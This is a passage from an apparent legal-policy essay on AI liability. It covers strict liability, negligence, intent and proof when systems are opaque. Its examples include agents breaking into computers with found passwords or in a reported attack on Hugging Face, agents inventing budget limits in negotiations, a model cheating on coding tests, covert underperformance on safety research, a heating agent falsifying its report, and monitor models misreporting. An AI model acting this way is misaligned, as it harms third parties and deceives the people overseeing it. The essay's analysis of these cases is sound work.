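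| Run the agent without oversight | 5 | 0 | 10 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Run the agent with oversight | 5 | 3 | 4 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Do not run the agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under negligence, the company pays for oversight because otherwise it would have to pay for the harm. (Even if a court charged it only for the $6 million of harm that oversight would have prevented, skipping oversight would leave it $1 million worse off.) Because it has taken reasonable care, it owes nothing for the remaining harm and makes a profit of $2 million. But other people suffer $4 million of harm, so society is $2 million worse off than if the agent had never run. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay that $4 million, so it would leave the agent switched off.

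Strict liability would not stop every risky agent. If this one were worth $8 million, the company could pay for oversight and all the remaining harm and still make $1 million, so it would run the agent under either rule. The choice of rule would only determine whether the company or the victims bore the $4 million in remaining harm.

Simple strict liability also gives potential victims less reason to protect themselves, because somebody else will pay. This matters more for harms that victims can do something to prevent. Hugging Face, for example, could fix flaws in its software, but it could hardly avoid other companies' agents altogether while running a public website.

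The difference between the two rules in the example depends on the $4 million. If oversight removed all the harm, both rules would lead to the same behaviour, so the argument for strict liability rests on harm that would happen even with careful oversight. Judge Richard Posner used similar reasoning in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He refused to apply strict liability because ordinary care would have prevented the leak. The Hugging Face attack may be more like that leak than like blasting, since OpenAI's own findings suggest that safeguards it already had would have made the attack much less likely. A negligence claim might therefore succeed there without any change in the law.

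### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has been the most persistent advocate of strict liability for advanced AI. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he compares developing the most capable systems to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, reaches a similar conclusion, partly because AI developers admit they do not know what it can do.

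Weil's main complaint in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) is that courts judge care too narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects that courts in AI cases would likewise ask whether the company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all when nobody knew how to align it reliably.

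He imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that a careful user would not notice. To win a negligence claim, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft. There may be no such precaution, but under strict liability the victims would not have to identify one.

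Weil also thinks that strict liability would make better use of what companies know. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he said its key advantage was that neither the government nor the company has to know in advance which steps will make a system safe. The company has to find out or pay damages. If it is unsure about a model, he would like it to wait, perhaps for six months, until researchers have better tools for inspecting the model's internals. This is Shavell's point about activity, since the useful precaution may be to release the model later, which a court applying negligence might never consider.

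People who disagree about AI risk could in theory accept the same liability rule. A developer that thinks its systems are safe should expect to pay very little, and if it is wrong, the victims will not bear the cost. Weil would add punitive damages for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to pay for.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, turned this approach into a model bill for American states. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The bill would also make the developer strictly liable, which California's section 1714.46 does not.

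### The case for negligence

AI developers can be held liable under the present rules. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) explains that the duty to take reasonable care applies to them by default, even if no legislature ever passes a law about AI. A developer that neglects the industry's best safety practices increases its exposure to liability. But how courts will apply the old rules is very uncertain, especially when someone else has misused a model, and the states may well differ.

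Following industry practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand reasoned that an entire industry can be careless, and held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings even though most tugs had none. But radios already existed, and a court cannot fault a developer for failing to use an alignment technique that nobody has invented.

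Weil doubts that a court could instead find that releasing the model was itself negligent, but Ramakrishnan argues that courts already make decisions of this kind. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent merely for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that argued in its defence that it had no way to prevent its model's dangerous behaviour would invite the jury to award punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had used this defence. They all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

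If he is right, a court in the worked example could find that running the agent was unreasonable because it did more harm than good, and the company would owe the $4 million under negligence too. Both rules would then lead the company to switch the agent off, but under negligence a jury has to work out whether the agent was worth running, while under strict liability the company does. Juries can probably recognise a model that nobody should have released, but they will find it much harder to recognise one like this agent, which is useful and well supervised yet slightly too dangerous to be worth running. Weil's argument seems stronger in those harder cases, which may be common.

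The main objection to strict liability is that companies would bear all the costs of AI but receive only part of the benefits. Suppose the agent in the example also produces $3 million a year in benefits for people who do not pay for it, perhaps by finding security flaws in free software. Society would now gain $1 million a year from running it, but the company would still lose $2 million under strict liability, so it would switch the agent off. Under negligence, it would keep the agent running.

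Liability could affect a developer's small decisions as well as its large ones. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it would have good reason to make the model refuse, even though most people ask for ordinary purposes. Refusing carries little legal risk for the developer, because people who go without an answer usually cannot sue.

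Shavell and Weil would deal with this by subsidising the benefits. This works in principle, but a general subsidy would not encourage the developer to answer the question about medicine. The government would have to pay for particular answers in particular circumstances, which is hardly practical. This difficulty is a serious objection to strict liability for everything an AI system does. It is a weaker objection to strict liability for hacking, theft and other conduct that would be wrong if a person did it, because the public loses very little when an AI system refuses to do those things.

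Kevin Frazier worries that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller companies at a disadvantage. Weil replied in 2025 that strict liability contains no detailed compliance rules that could vary between states. That addresses the burden of compliance, but liability itself could still hurt small developers more. A judgment that a large developer could pay out of a week's revenue might bankrupt a small one, and insurers may charge a lot for a risk they can't estimate. But exempting small developers would make their victims subsidise them, and those victims' injuries are no less serious because the developer was small.

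The Future of Life Institute bill protects small developers by covering only companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. It also applies only to catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths, property damage of more than $1 billion or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Hugging Face would probably not have qualified. A rule this narrow would leave nearly every AI injury so far to negligence law.

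Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that software has flourished in America partly because it has largely escaped tort liability, and that losing this protection could bring its dynamism "to a dramatic halt". He would like companies and their customers to divide most risks by contract. His proposal allows for terms that compensate outsiders, but outsiders, for whom strict liability is most useful, do not take part in the negotiations.

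Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern different uses of AI and different harms. There is little reason to treat a chatbot that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis like an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers just because both are AI systems.

### What strict liability still depends on

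Strict liability lets a court decide a case without learning whether the system was aligned. But somebody still has to decide which systems are dangerous enough for the rule to apply, just as somebody had to decide which animals were, such as tigers. A legislature can do this once for a whole class of systems without understanding any individual system, though it needs some evidence about how the class behaves.

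Misuse is harder to deal with. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to break into a crypto wallet. Few people would want the developer to pay for that. But if the rule excludes misuse, developers will say that the user asked for the harm, and the court will have to find out whether the system was following instructions. The rule would then depend on alignment, at least when the instructions are missing or disputed. A legislature could avoid this by making developers pay whether or not the system followed instructions, but that would discourage more useful work.

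Whether or not courts can apply strict liability, it only makes a company more careful if the company has a reasonable idea of what its system might do. If the company in the example believed the remaining harm was $1 million instead of $4 million, it would expect a profit of $1 million and run the agent. It might learn from its mistake after paying for several small accidents, but not if the first accident was a disaster. Good estimates are hard to get because, as Ozer and Nti found, a model's answers about hypothetical cases can be a poor guide to its conduct.

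The company must also be able to reduce the risk or stop. OpenAI could do so in July, when it interrupted its testing after an early warning but soon resumed. It might have investigated for longer if it had expected greater liability.

Liability cannot prevent harm by a system that the company no longer controls. The Animals Act has a sensible rule for escaped animals, which is that the last keeper remains responsible until somebody else becomes the keeper. A legislature could adopt the same rule for AI systems so that victims would have someone to sue. But the threat of damages works by influencing people's decisions, and once the company can no longer stop the system, its decisions no longer help. The threat has to deter the company earlier, while it can still choose not to train or run the system.

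At that stage, the company may be relying on other AI systems for advice. Ramakrishnan notes that developers already use their models to test and monitor the safety of other models. If those models are misaligned too, they may report that a dangerous system is safe. A company could then have every financial reason to be careful and still go ahead, because the reports gave it no reason to stop.

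## How can rules that depend on intent apply to an AI system?

Under strict liability, a court can ignore intent, but most serious crimes and many civil rules depend on it. A person who makes a false statement commits fraud only if they know it is false or do not care whether it is true. An American politician who sues for libel must show that the defendant knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Statutory damages for copyright infringement usually cannot exceed $30,000 per work, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

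Suppose a furniture retailer asks an AI agent to forecast next month's stock. The forecast depends on a supplier's shipping figures, which the retailer does not have. The agent finds a password for the supplier's database left on a public website, logs in and copies the figures. It writes in its reasoning text that the account belongs to another company but the task requires the data. Nobody at the retailer or the developer asked for this, and nobody finds out until later.

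An employee who did the same thing could face prosecution, but the agent cannot because it is not a legal person. No human had the knowledge that the crime requires.

### What the hacking statutes require

Section 502 of California's Penal Code, the computer-crime statute that LASST is using against OpenAI, requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly". The code defines "knowingly" as knowing the relevant facts, so a hacker who knows that an account is someone else's acts knowingly even if he thinks the access is legal. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Victims can sue for damages under both statutes, so these mental requirements apply in civil cases as well as criminal ones.

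The federal statute has a weaker intent requirement for the damage that follows a break-in. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student had released a program that copied itself between computers across the early internet. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines around the country. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. The ruling would not help the supplier much, because the retailer never meant its agent to enter the supplier's computer.

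The supplier could sue for negligence instead, but American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak. The theft of shipping figures may well cause only financial loss, so the supplier has good reason to prefer the hacking statutes if it can prove the mental element.

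### Testing a model for intention

It seems natural to say that the agent itself intended to get into the database. The computer science paper *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a precise definition of this kind of intent. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome by other means would have removed its reason to act as it did. More exactly, an alternative action would have been at least as good for the agent as the one it took if the outcome were guaranteed, but worse without the guarantee. The full definition also covers actions taken for several reasons at once.

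In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

Researchers can apply the same idea in experiments by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether a model changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues had a user tell GPT-4, a 2023 model, that he might be having a heart attack and ask whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him medical help.

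Investigators could test the retailer's agent in this way by giving it the shipping figures at the start. If it then left the supplier's database alone, they could conclude that it had originally logged in to get the figures. The definition also counts necessary steps towards a goal as intended, so the agent would have intended to get into the database too. If the login had crashed the database, the crash would be a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car.

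Tort law is stricter about side effects. It generally treats a result as intended if the person was substantially certain it would happen, so Bob would be liable for intentionally destroying a car that he knew the fire would reach. The definition is also of little help on permission. The agent was not trying to act without permission and would have used an account of its own just as readily. Section 502 requires knowledge that permission was missing, and investigators would need a different experiment to test for that, perhaps one that varied who owned the account.

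Such experiments can be misleading. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence helped the model detect what it was translating, or made it more cautious. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which could affect any experiment that changes the prompt.

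Even a perfect experiment would show only that the agent intended the break-in. The statutes apply to people and companies, so a court would still need a reason to hold one of them responsible for what the agent intended.

### Objective standards for people

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI systems have no intentions in the human sense and that the law already has two ways of dealing with this. It can presume that a system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the AI system.

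They apply this to a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. They would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training data, testing the system, filtering its output and warning users, since it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot was malicious. This is much as a court does when a product is badly designed. They also argue that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

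This would help the supplier if the retailer or the developer should have restricted the agent to authorised accounts. But a judge could not simply read "knowingly" in section 502 as "carelessly". The federal statute goes further and expressly bars civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. Congress would have to amend it before Ayres and Balkin's standard could apply there.

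Presuming intent is also difficult in criminal cases. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because this could relieve the prosecution of its burden of proof. Ayres and Balkin would apply their presumption to the AI system, not to the defendant, but the same objection would arise if prosecutors used it to prove the defendant's intent.

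### Treating some AI conduct as intentional

In *The Phantom Agent*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay say they think courts can go further without pretending that software has a mind. They point out that private intent often matters little in law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm later said he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Contracts made by software can also be binding even when no human has reviewed them.

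Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and hold the people behind the system responsible. They list five factors:

- how independently the system acted
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky the setting was, for example because the users were children

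The same conduct might therefore count as intentional in a tort case but not in a criminal one. The system would not become a legal person or gain any rights.

They support this with two experiments. In one, an agent had to build a small web server while the researchers' software introduced faults such as missing components and corrupted files. The agent sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never switched to a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences. They regularly misled each other, for instance by claiming budget limits that were not in their instructions.

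The negotiations are the strongest example in favor of the proposal. The agent invents a budget limit while doing the job it was given, and the company that sent it benefits. If a human negotiator did this, the company would generally be responsible for the misrepresentation. Companies should not be able to avoid that responsibility by replacing negotiators with software and arguing that software cannot lie.

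The factors are less convincing as a general test of intent. Persistence shows that an agent was pursuing something, but not that it knew it was doing wrong, and any capable agent is likely to be persistent. The last two factors are good reasons to protect victims, but they have little to do with intent. For example, an unexplained failure of an AI system in a hospital could still be an accident. It is also unclear how much weight each factor should have, so two judges could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same break-in.

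The agent in the retailer's case acted independently and found a way around an obstacle, so a sympathetic judge might treat the login as intentional and order the retailer to pay. The retailer's insurer might then refuse to cover the loss, because California does not allow insurers to cover losses caused by the insured's own wilful acts. To avoid this, the court would need to make clear that the retailer was liable in the way an employer is liable for an employee's wilful acts, which insurers can cover.

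Gervais and Nay do not want to attribute criminal intent to AI systems, because a system cannot deserve blame or meaningfully suffer punishment. They would consider whether the people who deployed it were reckless, that is, whether they consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. As evidence about agents' behaviour accumulates, those people will find it harder to deny knowing of the risk. This approach is sensible, but it would not lead to a hacking conviction here, because under the federal statute recklessness about damage can be enough only after an intentional break-in.

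### The programmer's state of mind

A court could also ask what the people who made the software were thinking. The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned a cryptocurrency exchange, Quoine. In April 2017, a technical oversight cut off the exchange's own trading program from market prices, and most of the orders on the exchange disappeared. Software owned by B2C2, a trading company, then fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. It sold roughly 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin to two customers whose positions the exchange was automatically closing.

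Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the customers had made a fundamental mistake about the price and that B2C2 had known, or should have known, this. But no human at B2C2 had been aware of the trades when they happened. The judges decided by four votes to one that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, Maxime Boonen, at any time from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. He had set the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions, not to exploit anyone's mistake. Quoine was therefore liable for cancelling the trades.

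The majority emphasised that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. It did only what Boonen had programmed it to do, so his reasons were a good guide to its behaviour. The trial judge had suggested that the law might need to develop for an AI system that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

Nobody wrote a rule telling the retailer's agent what to do with a stray password. Its developer's engineers chose training data and rewards, and the agent's behaviour emerged from these in ways no engineer specifically decided. Its behaviour may also vary from one attempt to the next. In Ozer and Nti's coding experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in most attempts but not all, and its engineers' intentions cannot explain the difference.

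Part of the reasoning in *Quoine* can still be useful. The Singapore Court of Appeal expected a programmer to foresee only the type of mistake, not the exact one. It also said that someone who later learned of the problem and kept the program running to exploit it could not rely on having been innocent at the start. A court could similarly ask whether the developer knew that its agents sometimes used other people's passwords and kept selling the agents because customers liked the results. Knowing only that agents occasionally do unexpected things would be much weaker evidence.

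The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if he had known what was happening. Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", so he had recognised at once that something was badly wrong. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have allowed the trades to be reversed.

Mance's approach copes better with learned behaviour because it does not depend on what the programmers foresaw. Any honest employee watching the retailer's agent would have seen that it was using another company's account. But he was proposing to undo an undeserved windfall, which does not require anyone to be at fault. His reasoning might support an order to delete the shipping figures, but it would not justify convicting the retailer of a crime because of what an imaginary observer would have known.

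### Innocent agents

Criminals sometimes commit crimes through people who do not know they are taking part. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an old English case, *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The wife was not guilty because she did not know about the poison, but her husband was guilty of murder even though he had not given the child the apple himself. Lawyers call someone in the wife's position an innocent agent.

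Under a similar rule in American federal law, anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves is as guilty as if they had done it. If a manager at the retailer had told the AI agent to break into the supplier's database, he could not defend himself by saying that the agent did it. It would not matter whether the court called the AI an innocent agent or a tool.

But this rule works only when someone meant the crime to happen. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to do the physical work. Neither the user nor the developer intended this, and each worker may know only about their own task. Krook concludes that nobody is criminally liable unless the workers knew what they were involved in.

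This may be too pessimistic about a pyramid scheme, which takes weeks to grow. A user who discovers the scheme and keeps it going has, from then on, all the knowledge a prosecutor needs to prove. The gap is more serious for a break-in, which can be over in minutes. The retailer's managers may be guilty if they find out afterwards and let the agent log in again, but that does not make them guilty of the first login.

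An AI agent may commit a worse crime than its user intended. Krook suggests that in English law the user would usually be liable for a more serious crime of the same kind if they foresaw that it might happen. But the UK Supreme Court decided in *R v Jogee* (2016) that foresight is only evidence of intent. Users could therefore escape liability for some crimes that they knew an agent might commit.

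Krook would fill the gap partly by making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. That would make convictions easier, but it seems harsh on someone who was paid to run an errand and didn't know what it was for.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Under current hacking statutes, a prosecutor or claimant would have to look for knowledge among the humans involved. If the defendant is a company, the court also has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. Section 502 covers access to "any" computer, so the humans do not need to know which computer the agent is entering, but they probably need to know that it is entering someone's computer without permission.

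This could be important in LASST's suit over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were "running amok". Even if this is true, an agent can ignore OpenAI's own restrictions without entering anyone else's computer. LASST would have a much stronger case if it could show that staff knew the agents were getting into other organisations' systems.

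Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court said wilful blindness requires a person to believe a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Gervais and Nay think a court could sometimes infer wilful blindness when a company declines to test how its system behaves under stress. Failing to read millions of lines of logs would probably not be enough, but turning off a monitoring tool because it kept reporting break-ins might be.

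The law normally treats a company as knowing what its human agents know about the work they do for it. If the same were true of AI agents, the law would treat the retailer as having known that the account was not its own. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a companion to the one on torts, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. Lotz quotes LASST as arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", but "agent" is an engineer's term here.

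There is a reasonable argument for changing this. If a clerk had used the supplier's password, the retailer could not have avoided civil liability merely because its managers did not know, and it seems odd that replacing the clerk with software should improve its position. But if the law changed, a company would be liable for "knowing" something that nobody there knew or could easily have discovered. That is close to strict liability, which may be acceptable in a claim for compensation but is a poor basis for a criminal conviction.

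Courts would find it hard to accept the argument in civil cases but reject it in criminal ones, because the same statutory words define both the crime and the civil claim. For this reason, a federal appeals court interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009), a civil case. A legislature could solve the problem by writing separate rules for compensation.

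The agent's reasoning text could still be useful evidence. If a human hacker had written that his attack was "arguably unauthorized", as one of OpenAI's agents did, that would be strong evidence that he knew he had no permission. The same words from an AI agent suggest that the break-in was not a simple malfunction, although such text is not always a reliable account of why a model acted. They do not show that any human knew the attack was unauthorized. But if an employee read the text during the attack and let the agent continue, the employee's own knowledge might be enough to meet the legal requirement.

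If the law treated an AI agent's written reasoning as the company's own knowledge, companies would also have a reason to keep less of it. A developer that saved readable records would be easier to sue than one that deleted them or trained its models to reason in a form nobody could read. This would be bad for safety, because the records help staff notice misaligned behaviour before it does harm.

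### Accident and malice

The main objection to objective standards is that they ignore the moral difference between carelessness and intent, which almost everyone recognises. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". A retailer that carelessly lets its agent get into a supplier's database behaves less badly than one that sends the agent to steal.

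Ayres and Balkin reply that the best reason for requiring proof of a guilty mind is to protect human liberty. They cite *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person who sent threatening messages had some awareness that the messages were threatening. Without that requirement, people might avoid saying lawful things for fear of prosecution. An AI program has no liberty to protect and does not fear being sued.

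AI companies fear being held liable for negligence. A company liable for every careless falsehood might stop its chatbot from discussing politicians at all, which would be a loss to its users. Ayres and Balkin answer that a listener's interest in hearing something does not normally change the standard for liability. But under their proposal, a politician would have to prove actual malice against a newspaper and only negligence against a chatbot company, even if both had published the same sentence. Courts might not accept this difference.

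Compensation and punishment can have different standards. The supplier's loss is the same whether the retailer was careless or dishonest, so an objective standard is a fair way to decide who should pay for it. Courts can reserve punitive damages and criminal convictions for people who intended the harm or consciously took the risk. Ayres and Balkin leave room for this distinction. They would treat someone as malicious who deliberately uses a chatbot to produce defamatory material about a public figure and publishes it, whether or not it is true.

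Under this approach, some break-ins by AI agents would go unpunished. That seems right when nobody intended the break-in or had reason to expect it. It is harder to accept when a company knows that its agents occasionally break into other companies' systems and keeps using them because they are profitable. Such a company is not quite the same as an ordinary hacker, but its conduct would usually be called reckless. A legislature could make it an offence to run an agent recklessly if the agent then breaks into someone's computer.

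## What can an injured person prove when the system cannot be explained?

A translator in Munich who works from home installs an AI agent in January 2027 to manage her heating, and asks it to cut her bills. For a few weeks it learns her habits and saves her money. On a freezing night, the heating goes off. The low-temperature alarm does not sound, and the agent's morning report gives a normal temperature. A pipe bursts, and she slips on the wet floor and breaks her wrist. The water also ruins the floor, a computer she uses only for work, and a hard disk full of family photographs.

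The injured person must prove what went wrong, though she may not have to prove that anyone intended it. Three things could stop her. Perhaps nobody, including the developer, can explain why the agent acted as it did. The developer may know from its tests that the agent sometimes turns off alarms, but keep the results secret. Or the agent's records may be false, as the morning report was.

If nobody can explain the agent's behavior, the injured person will find it hard to prove a breach of duty, because she cannot say what the developer should have done differently. She will also struggle to show that a different choice by the developer would have kept the heating on. Secrecy mainly makes breach and foreseeability harder to prove, since the evidence of what the developer tested and expected is in its own files. If the records are false, she may be unable to prove even that the agent caused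 the failure, rather than a broken boiler or sensor.

### Bathaee's black boxes

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the American lawyer Yavar Bathaee argues that many of the law's usual tests would fail when applied to opaque AI systems. He calls a system a strong black box if nobody can find out, even afterwards, how it reached a decision or which information mattered most to it. If experts can probe the system to get a rough ranking of what mattered, he calls it a weak black box.

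Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and Bathaee argues that if the people who built a system cannot predict what it will do, a reasonable person cannot either. This goes too far for the Munich case, because courts ask only about the general kind of harm, and anyone can foresee that software controlling the heating might leave a house cold. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) proposes asking whether each party behaved responsibly given what it knew about the system's tendencies, which also doesn't require anyone to predict a particular decision. Bathaee's argument is stronger when the harm is remote from the agent's job. Few people in 2018 would have expected the heating agent to break into the power company's billing system, though that would be less surprising since the attack on Hugging Face.

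His example of causation is an investment fund that uses an AI system to choose investments. The system picks a company that has lied about a research project. To sue for fraud, the fund generally has to show that it relied on the lie, but nobody may be able to tell whether the figures from the sham project affected the system's choice. An expert could test this by changing those figures and running the system again. The test would work only with a weak black box, and only if the fund had kept a copy of the system as it was on the day of the purchase.

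One solution would be to make the company prove that the lie made no difference. Bathaee objects that this only gives the other side the same impossible task. That is true if the purpose is to find out what happened. But the burden of proof also determines who loses when nobody can find out, and there is a good argument for making that the party that chose to build or run the opaque system. (In the fund's case, that would be the fund itself.)

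Bathaee proposes keeping the ordinary tests for liability when a person merely consults an AI system, and applying them to that person. When the system acts by itself, he would make liability easier to establish and have courts consider how transparent the system was, how its makers or users had constrained it, and how closely they watched it.

### Testing a system nobody can explain

Claimants can often prove causation without explaining how the system works. Experts can run it many times with and without a precaution and compare how often the harm occurs. Ozer and Nti used a similar method to show that one extra instruction stopped their coding agents from cheating, and they did not need to know how the models worked internally. In Bathaee's terms, those models were weak black boxes.

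Suppose harm occurs in a proportion *p* of runs without the precaution and a smaller proportion *q* with it. If the precaution causes no accidents of its own, it would have prevented (*p* − *q*) / *p* of the harm. If the precaution more than halves the rate of harm, this fraction is more than half, which meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not".

American courts already use this arithmetic for drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court required families to show that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If the heating agent silenced the alarm on 50 of 1,000 simulated cold nights, but on only 10 when a rule forbade it to touch the alarm, the rule would have prevented 80% of these failures. OpenAI found that its public safeguards cut attempted attacks more than a hundredfold, which implies that they prevented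 over 99% of attempts in that test.

The defendant would question whether the simulation resembled the night of the incident, and whether the model had behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested. The claimant also needs access to the version of the model that caused the harm, which the developer controls and may have retired.

Even good tests may not reveal who was careless. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. The company could not find the exact cause. A customer harmed by such behaviour could prove that the model had a fault, but would find it much harder to prove that a particular training decision was negligent.

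Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts treat an AI system's observable characteristics as indirect evidence of the intent, foresight and care of the people behind it. This is sensible for foresight, because a developer can measure how often its agent misbehaves. It is less convincing for care, because even a careful developer may not know how to remove a tendency it has measured.

### Older rules for missing evidence

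Secrecy is the easiest of these problems to overcome, at least in the United States. A claimant can obtain test results, internal messages and logs through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. A company cannot refuse merely because the material is a trade secret, though a judge can restrict who sees it.

In *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), a Camry had sped out of control and crashed, killing a passenger. An expert who had examined Toyota's source code testified that software faults could have caused the acceleration, and the Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million. Courts have also required AI companies to disclose evidence. In November 2025, for example, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations for their copyright suit.

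But a claimant usually has to state a plausible case before discovery begins, and Bathaee worries that some claims about opaque systems will fail before any expert can examine the systems. Discovery also cannot produce an explanation that does not exist. Toyota's engineers had written the code, so another engineer could read it. An AI model's behaviour comes mostly from a vast set of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read in the same way, so a copy of the model is useful mainly because an expert can run it.

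Another rule, res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an upper window onto a man in a Liverpool street. He could not prove how it had happened, but barrels rarely fall out of windows unless somebody is careless, so the court held that the flour dealer had to show otherwise.

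The accident must be of a kind that usually results from negligence, and traditionally the defendant must have had control of whatever caused it. Control would be fairly easy to show for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them. It is harder to show for the heating agent, because the homeowner gave the instructions and owns the boiler. The more serious difficulty is that negligence may not be the usual cause of misaligned acts. If even careful developers cannot reliably align their systems, a misaligned act is weak evidence of carelessness, and a developer could defend itself by pointing to how little anyone knows about alignment.

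The malfunction doctrine in product liability avoids this difficulty because the jury infers a defect, not negligence. Under the *Restatement*'s rules on products, a jury may infer that a defect caused the harm without knowing what the defect was, provided the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. In 2013, a federal judge in California let a suit over another runaway Camry go to trial even though the driver's experts could not identify the precise software fault.

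An injured person can most easily prove a defect without explaining the system when the product plainly fails to do its job. A car that speeds up while the driver is braking has malfunctioned. It is harder when an agent turns off the heating to save money, because the agent arguably did its job, but to excess, and the developer will say that it was following the owner's instructions. The injured person would also have to rule out the boiler, the sensor and her own settings as the sole cause, which is difficult without reliable records. In an American court, she might first have to argue that the agent was a product.

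### A claim under the EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, resolves that last issue by defining software as a product. It imposes strict liability for products placed on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.) Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. The Munich agent first went on sale in January 2027, so its owner can use the new rules.

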